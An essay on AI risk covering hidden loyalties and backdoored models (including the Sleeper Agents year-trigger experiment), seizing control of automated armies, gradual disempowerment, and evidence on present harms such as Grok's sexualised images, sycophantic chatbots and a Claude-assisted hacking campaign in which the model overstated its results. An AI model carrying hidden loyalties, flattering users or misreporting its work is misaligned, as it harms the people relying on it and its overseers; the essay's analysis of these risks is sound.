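A military AI system could become openly loyal to one leader through an ordinary-looking decision about who commands it. If its developers build it to follow the head of state's orders, it will follow illegal ones too unless they also train it to refuse. A system that did refuse illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid to disobey. So it matters a great deal who writes the rules about which orders the system obeys, and whether courts and legislators can inspect them.

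A hidden loyalty would be harder to catch. An executive, an employee or a foreign spy could secretly train a model to serve them, and it would behave normally until it had a chance to act on their behalf. If several ministries and the army used the same model, all of them would be compromised. A model that helped to train its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

There is some experimental evidence that hidden behaviour can survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Recognising a year is far simpler than judging when a coup might succeed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could conspire competently.

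AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so for a time they have exclusive access. If one company could run AI equivalent to millions of expert researchers, the few people directing it could look for security flaws, design weapons or plan a takeover with far more help than anyone trying to stop them. Chan and colleagues add that these people could use targeted persuasion on key decision-makers.

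Keeping dangerous models away from criminals also keeps them away from the public, so precautions against misuse can concentrate access further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. A compromise might be to give courts, legislators and outside inspectors the same models as the executive, without releasing them to the public.

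### What robots add to a coup

Software alone could read a country's messages, pick out the opposition and shut down its phones, but a coup also needs people or machines on the spot to remove legislators from a building. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who builds a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow every order and put down uprisings.

A coup might not need many machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a coup might take thousands of capable robots rather than millions. But the robots would have to be much more capable than today's humanoids, and Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that armed forces did not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. Drones are more developed,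 but they can't guard doors or make arrests.

An automated army also creates a new way to take power, because whoever controls its software controls the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, insiders, political subversion and cyberattacks as possible means. A successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of the army's weapons, whereas an ordinary attack would only destroy some of them. The people who build and maintain the systems may have the best opportunity to take control.

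Robots would also weaken quieter forms of resistance. A general strike would be much less of a threat if machines ran the ports and power stations instead of people. Perlo and colleagues note that robots can carry cameras and microphones to places that fixed ones don't cover, which would help a government find its critics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that democratic governments, too, have significantly increased their investment in AI surveillance.

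People still repair the robots, and mechanics can refuse to work just as soldiers can refuse to fight. Mechanics would be a weaker check on power than soldiers, because there are fewer of them and a machine can run for a while without repairs. This check would disappear if robots could maintain each other.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what its users asked. Their premise is that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need people to function. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

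Companies pay people to work, and people spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP. If machines did the work, less of the money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted. Competition would also push companies to drop human oversight. Students would stop learning trades they expected machines to take over, which would leave fewer skilled people and give companies more reason to use machines.

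Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, but it would require a much more extreme change than relative disempowerment, because people would have to lose their property and public support as well as their wages.

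The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs compete for followers, and one that ruins the community holding it tends to die out with that community. This has roughly limited how harmful an idea can be and still spread. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could keep an idea going even if it harmed the people exposed to it.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company, Meta. But companies now adjust their public models to prevent this, which shows that people can still get rid of a pattern they dislike.

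Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work arguing that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Co-author David Duvenaud goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. He puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, a personal judgement that cannot be derived from the paper's argument.

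Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on a healthy government to correct the economy, or a healthy culture to correct the government, can backfire. If machines take most jobs, the government might tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could pay their rent, but they would depend on the government for money, while the government would depend on the AI companies for taxes instead of on them. The companies could resist a higher tax by threatening to leave, lobbying heavily, and influencing the news that voters get through their products, and the public would have fewer ways to insist on it.

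Companies have done this before with fewer resources. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes, but it eventually lost many of those fights, and cigarette taxes and smoking bans are now common. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that influence can spread from one part of society to another, but they don't estimate how strong the effect is or how it compares with the forces opposing it.

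### How well does the comparison with oil states fit?

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, is based on the same comparison. It argues that once AI does the work, powerful people lose their incentive to invest in everyone else.

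The "resource curse" is the idea that resource-rich states tend to do worse on democracy and development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) rightly calls it a hypothesis, since political scientists disagree about how much damage oil does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits.

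If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters is who receives the money. A government that owned the AI companies would be more like a modern oil state than a government that taxed private ones. If the companies were private, more of the power might go to their owners. Unlike oil fields, data centres can also be moved, so a government that depended on AI for its revenue might have to please a few companies in a way that an oil state doesn't.

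Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana has held regular elections since independence while relying heavily on diamonds. Both cases suggest that institutions built before resource wealth arrives can survive it, which is encouraging for countries that already have fair elections and working courts.

But Norway still needs its citizens, who do most of the country's work, pay taxes on their wages and serve in its army. Even a repressive oil state needs people to staff its police. A government with an automated army, police and factories could need far fewer people, so the comparison may understate the danger in this respect.

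The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that people's power depends mainly on the taxes they pay. People who pay no income tax still vote, and politicians compete for pensioners' votes although most pensioners no longer work. He thinks ordinary people's leverage comes more from what they could do if the government ignored them, including refusing to work. This seems right, so a government could get most of its revenue from AI companies and still respond to its people if it needed them for other things. It would be much worse if the government stopped needing human workers, soldiers and officials all at once.

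*Position* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing the use of AI models while they still have an incentive to look after citizens.

### A country that pulls ahead

The same worry applies between countries. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. An industrial explosion could similarly widen a small lead in the number of machines. Suppose two countries' robot fleets grow at the same rate, but one country started a year earlier. If fleets double every year, the leader always has twice as many robots. If they double every three months, the same one-year lead gives it 16 times as many.

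For such a lead to last, the leader would have to use it before the rival caught up, or find a way to hold the rival back. Past leaders have mostly failed to do either. Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery secret, and the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent people urged it to threaten or attack the Soviet Union then, but it didn't. A leader would be more tempted to use a 16-fold advantage in machines if it would lose little by doing so.

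*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if the United States clearly pulled away from China in AI, China might try to stop it by force while that was still possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, beginning with cyberattacks and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. The three hope the threat of sabotage alone would deter states from making such a bid. But the threat could also encourage the leader to hide its progress or move faster, and a government could attack because it overestimated how far ahead its rival was.

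Nuclear weapons make a quick conquest less likely, because a country facing defeat by a robot army could still threaten to use them. That protection would weaken if AI helped the attacker find missile submarines or disable the systems that launch missiles. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers.

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a leading AI company, so they would choose a supplier rather than compete for the lead. If a country's factories, hospitals and police all ran on imported models and robots, the supplier could demand a great deal by threatening to withhold updates and spare parts.

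### Votes, property and resistance

People would begin this transition with considerable power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that responds to worries about gradual disempowerment, says they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi to argue that the American Constitution protected property so strongly that voters were powerless against owners. This goes too far, since American voters have won income taxes, minimum wages and the break-up of monopolies. But they won them when employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers, so these victories don't show what votes alone could achieve.

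Property could give people some protection too. Someone with shares in AI companies would gain from automation, and an AI assistant could help them invest, read a contract or challenge an official decision. However, the leading AI companies gained much of their value while they were private, when American rules kept most people from buying shares. Savings are also riskier to depend on than wages, because a person whose work nobody needs can't earn back what they lose.

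The spread of technology also works against concentration. Freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so journalists, lawyers and opposition parties can have AI nearly as capable as the government's. But they will have far less of it, and a citizens' group that can afford to run ten copies of a model is in a weak position against a ministry running a million, even if the copies are identical. Open models therefore help most with tasks where one good answer is enough, such as finding the flaw in a proposed law.

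Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that power could pass to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials once other people's work had no economic value. But he sees little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals they didn't want.

One possible answer is that AI could serve the institution rather than the person in charge of it. Britain still passes laws in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in them, and a president who approved whatever an AI system drafted could end up in a similar position. But British kings lost their power only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which suggests that people at the top notice and fight back. Davidson's objection is a good one against the claim that all of humanity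 would lose control, but people outside the small group he describes could still lose it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He thinks they include the feedback that makes each problem worse but ignore the feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political movements and changing opinions of AI. He also expects people to react to what they believe is coming, as when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank, so the worst disruption might come before the technology does.

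He is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting, and local campaigns have already stopped data centres. He is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise, and list ways to strengthen human influence. They doubt that resistance would succeed, because any company or country that holds back is at a disadvantage while others go ahead. Resistance is also most effective early, while people can still strike, refuse orders or withhold taxes. Qureshi's interview with Hadshar includes the more hopeful point that societies can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances.

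### Signs that people are losing influence

Labour's share of income is the most obvious measure, but it is hard to interpret. In the United States it had been falling since around 2000, long before generative AI, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies. It could also stay high while most people's influence fell, for instance if a few well-paid specialists earned most of the wages. A sharp fall in many countries at once, concentrated in industries that had adopted AI, would be much stronger evidence.

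How much a government depends on taxing work is a more direct sign of whether it needs workers. The American federal government still relies mostly on taxes that fall largely on wages, so it is very far from a rentier state. If taxes on a handful of AI companies replaced most of that revenue, the comparison with oil would be much more relevant.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including how much money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the share of popular culture that people still create, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Some of these measures would be easy to misread. For example, Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a sign that people can no longer understand the law, but tax codes were already hard to understand long before lawmakers had AI.

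In police forces and armies, the number of people who could still stop an operation matters more than the number of robots. A police force with a thousand drones still has a human check if an officer must approve each arrest, has time to think, and can refuse without losing her job. That check is missing in a force with only fifty drones if they act on a minister's order alone. Governments could publish their rules on who must approve an operation without revealing military secrets, and a refusal to do so would be a reason for concern.

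## What harm do deployed systems do now?

Most of the dangers discussed so far lie in the future, but harms that have already happened aren't always easier to measure. This requires finding the cases, counting them and working out whether they would have happened without AI, and several of the best-known figures contain an error from one of these steps. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to the same field as work on catastrophes. If so, both should meet the same standard of evidence.

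### The images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find the women in 525,000 of these images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimate that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

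The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images over 11 days. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the figure includes images of men and children, and that CCDH's definition covers people in swimwear. The two estimates are compatible because they count different things.

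The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and wrong guesses about age could widen it.

Later accounts left out these qualifications. CCDH did not look at users' prompts or the original photos, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Yet the machine-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images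 of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 was a central estimate, and an image of a child in swimwear doesn't necessarily meet the legal definition.

Even the lowest estimate is very large, and AI is clearly the cause. People could fake such pictures before, but they seem to have made far fewer. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January and later stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothes, but these limits did not cover Grok's app or website. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

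Regulators have been slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom, the British regulator, said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

### Over a million reports without an AI-made image

American companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. This increase may not reflect a similar rise in AI-made abuse images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 total as follows:

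| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's submissions, which contained nothing investigators could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse material with AI tools, without written prompts | over 145,000 |
| A link to generative AI, with too little detail to say what kind | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | over 30,000 |
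| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon was scanning its training data for matches with known images of real victims, and that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box covering both such scans and newly generated images. None of the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-made material. Many may not have concerned abuse at all, since the company told reporters that its scan produced "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Meanwhile, a newspaper had run a headline saying that AI-made abuse images were flooding the internet,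 and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

In January 2026, Pfefferkorn concluded that there were very few reports of AI-made material. The breakdown NCMEC published two months later included tens of thousands of attempts to generate abuse material. That is a serious problem even if it is a small share of the 1.5 million reports, so Pfefferkorn's conclusion seems too reassuring.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has a firmer count because its analysts assess each image against the law. They confirmed 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* reports 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The charity's headline figure, a 26,362% rise, is so large mostly because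 it found so few videos in 2024. These counts are minimums, and they depend partly on how hard analysts look.

Children are also reporting fake sexual images of themselves. A British service for removing such images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some may involve ordinary image editing rather than AI.

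### Chatbots, suicide and delusion

Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, which can make a chatbot agree with someone who needs to hear the opposite. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in very long conversations, which lonely or delusional people are likely to have.

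In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures measure distress among users, not harm from the chatbot. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large would have many users in crisis even if it harmed nobody.

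The evidence that chatbots cause deaths comes mostly from lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed that November, four over suicides and the others over delusions and other psychological harm. In an earlier case, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued the chatbot company Character.AI over his death. A federal judge let most of that case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it and several similar cases, which leaves open whether the chatbot caused his death.

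Nobody knows whether chatbots on balance increase or reduce suicide. Some of the published extracts from chatbot transcripts are appalling, but transcripts can't establish what the person would have done without the chatbot. Chatbots may also help some people. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built for therapy, people with depression improved more than people on a waiting list. But staff monitored those conversations, and the trial had only about 200 participants, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

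### Discrimination

A system can discriminate because its training data contained few examples of some groups or because it learned from people's past decisions. For example, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software police used to search for a suspect's face among stored photographs. The results, which became public in December 2025, show that at one setting the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The software itself caused that difference. The test doesn't show how many people police wrongly questioned or arrested, which also depends on the setting officers used and how carefully they checked the suggestions.

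The largest case about AI in hiring is still unproven. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates against older people, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join his age claim. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They chose whom to investigate partly by using a self-learning risk model that took nationality into account. AI's share of the harm is uncertain, because officials applying very harsh rules made the demands that families repay everything.

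### Fraud and cyberattacks

AI makes it easy to imitate someone convincingly. In early 2024, scammers used deepfakes of a chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million.

Estimating how much fraud AI adds overall is much harder. Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, but they often can't tell whether a message or voice came from AI. Deloitte projects that fraud using generative AI could cost Americans $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is almost as large as the $12.5 billion in losses the FBI recorded that year for all internet crime, so it can't be a measurement of AI's contribution.

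The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from the AI companies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. By its estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. Outsiders couldn't check this account. Skilled hackers might have broken into the same organisations without AI, so the case is stronger evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it increases the number of victims.

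### False information in law and medicine

Language models sometimes invent court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and it had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025. That total is a minimum, since some inventions go unnoticed. These errors are unusually easy to trace to AI because a judge can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist. Specialist tools also make mistakes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that leading legal research products gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions, though it tested versions from 2024.

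There is no comparable register for medicine, and much of the evidence consists of single cases. Doctors in Seattle described a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital. Broader evidence comes from a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* (2026), in which Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations. Working alone, language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. The users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. Those models are now old, and better ones may ask more questions.

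AI can reduce harm in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort and mark the scans found 29% more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists and had 44% fewer scans to read. The AI was a specialised image reader, not a chatbot.

### Cars, robots and weapons

Automated cars have the best safety data, because researchers can use the distance driven to estimate how many crashes to expect. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel by January 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They work for Waymo, but they published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

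This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries where they operate, mostly in cities with mild weather, but 56.7 million miles is too few to show whether they reduce deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so at that rate there would be fewer than one death over that distance. Other companies' cars may be worse. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, which has since closed its service, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path.

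Driver-assistance systems, which require a person to keep watching the road, have a poorer record. In 2024 the American road safety regulator linked Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it in foreseeable ways. That count doesn't show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because there are no comparable mileage figures to set it against.

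Industrial robots kill very few people. A study of American records found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017, while all workplace accidents kill around 5,000 Americans a year. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but a study of Amazon warehouses by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that robots reduced severe injuries by about 40% and increased minor ones by 77%. A likely reason is that robots take over the heaviest tasks, and people then have to repeat the remaining ones faster. Hardly any of these robots run on generative models, so the figures are a weak guide to the newest machines.

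Deployed systems could do the most harm in war, where the evidence is also poorest. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time and sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked targets independently. Even if the officers are right, nobody can say how many deaths the software caused, because commanders also decided how many civilians they were willing to kill in each strike.

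### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and expects their use to more than double by 2030. AI is the main reason for the expected growth, but in 2024 most of the electricity data centres used went to other computing. Operators rarely publish how much goes to AI, so AI's share is an estimate.

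A single chat uses very little electricity. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant in 2025. If each of the 2.5 billion requests that ChatGPT handled daily that year had used the same amount, the total would have been about 0.2 terawatt-hours a year, or a two-thousandth of what data centres used. Training, video and agents that run for hours use far more per task, so a typical chat is a poor guide to AI's total demand. The damage depends on where the electricity comes from, and it can be considerable for people who live near a new gas plant even if AI's share of global electricity use stays small.

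### How counting methods distort the picture

Incident databases depend heavily on the news. The OECD's monitor uses software to find press reports of AI harm, and the AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024. A rise in entries may therefore mean more harm or more journalists writing about AI. Entries also differ in scale, since a single one can cover one lawyer's invented citation or Grok's millions of images.

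Court records contain more detail and sworn evidence, but they include only people who knew what had happened and could either afford to sue or find a lawyer to take the case. Companies often settle before a court examines the cause.

Regulators can require reports, but many of these leave out the figures needed to calculate a rate. American rules make companies report certain crashes of automated cars but not the miles those cars drove. Companies may also leave out the riskiest part of their business. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Outside researchers could check such claims if they had the data, but Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on the problem by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems.

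Surveys reach people who never complain to anyone. In 2025 Thorn, a child-protection charity, surveyed about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and one in 17 said that someone had made a fake nude of them. If that rate holds nationally, far more young people have been affected than contact any hotline. But respondents may misremember or interpret a question differently, and they can't report harm they don't know about. For example, a job applicant ranked last by a hiring program usually gets the same rejection email as the other rejected applicants.

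The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, supports this reading for criminal uses of AI. It finds that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but there is still limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

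## How should possible catastrophes be weighed against present harms?

Counts of present harms are incomplete, but they are based on real cases. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind that worries researchers most, so any comparison has to start from experts' guesses. These guesses differ enormously, partly because different researchers have asked the experts different questions.

### What experts said, and what nobody asked them

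*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies and nine worked at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most often because they thought it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

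This doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics, but people who have thought a lot about a risk are more likely to think it matters. Field and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

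AI Impacts did ask for a probability, in a much larger survey. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) later put the same wording to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they don't reflect anything that happened in between.

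The answers varied widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. Wording also strongly affects the answers in surveys like this. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the typical answer gave an even chance by 2042. When it asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098.

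Estimates of 10% are common, but they don't all refer to the same outcome or period. The AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes the far stronger claim that the chance of extinction alone is more than 10% within a decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The language models also gave about 10%, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating published surveys. Some people who give this figure may also be repeating surveys.

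The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP. In an earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), the panel included 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy institute staff. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

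| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Turning these figures into one overall probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier LEAP round, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of events, as a comment below the forum post *Introducing LEAP* points out. The average answer was 23%. This isn't necessarily the probability of rapid progress, because someone could be almost certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

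A looser definition of catastrophe produces much higher risk estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts, few of whom worked at leading AI companies. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These are serious harms, but they are very different from the death of one person in ten.

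None of these researchers asked how much the danger depends on AI's ability to act in the physical world. Field and colleagues' prepared questions were all about AI research. AI Impacts' definition of advanced AI covers every task, including manual ones. LEAP's rapid scenario has AI matching the best people at both mental and physical work, and an earlier LEAP round also covered robotics. But nobody asked the experts to compare a world where software is superhuman and robots are clumsy with one where both are superhuman. There is therefore no expert estimate of the risk from self-improvement combined with physical control, or of how much of the risk would remain without the robots.

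### An example of expected loss

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a steady harm is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The world has about 8 billion people, so an event that killed 1% of them would kill 80 million. A 1% chance of such an event within ten years gives an expected loss of 800,000 deaths, or 80,000 a year, which is about twice the number who die on American roads each year. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is 800 deaths a year.

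| Chance within ten years | Kills 1% of humanity | Kills 10% | Kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 a year | 800,000 a year | 8 million a year |
| 0.1% | 8,000 a year | 80,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| 0.01% | 800 a year | 8,000 a year | 80,000 a year |

Even 800 expected deaths a year is probably more than the documented civilian deaths from AI so far, such as those in Autopilot crashes and the suicides that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. But most present harms aren't deaths, and comparing them with deaths requires deciding how many are as bad as one death. Suppose, arbitrarily, that the number is 1,000 for sexualised images of women made without their consent. The lowest estimate for Grok is 1.8 million images in nine days. If all of them were of that kind, they would count as 1,800 deaths. That would outweigh a year's expected deaths from the possible catastrophe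 if its probability were 0.01%, but not if it were 1%.

Nobody can measure that probability, and waiting won't help much. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the 1% figure is right and 99.99% if the 0.01% figure is right. Someone who starts by giving the two figures equal weight would, after ten safe years, give the lower one a weight of 50.2%.

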